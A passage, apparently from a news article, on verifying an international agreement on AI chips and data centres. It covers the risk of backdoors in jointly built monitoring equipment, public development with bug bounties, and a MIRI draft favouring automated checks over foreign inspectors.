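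Some risk would remain, because inspectors in a data centre might notice how its owner protects it, and either government might hide a backdoor in jointly built monitoring equipment. The paper suggests developing the equipment in public and paying people to find such flaws. The MIRI draft would let sensitive military and intelligence sites rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, but it cites an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to go inside or make sure the chips stayed switched off.
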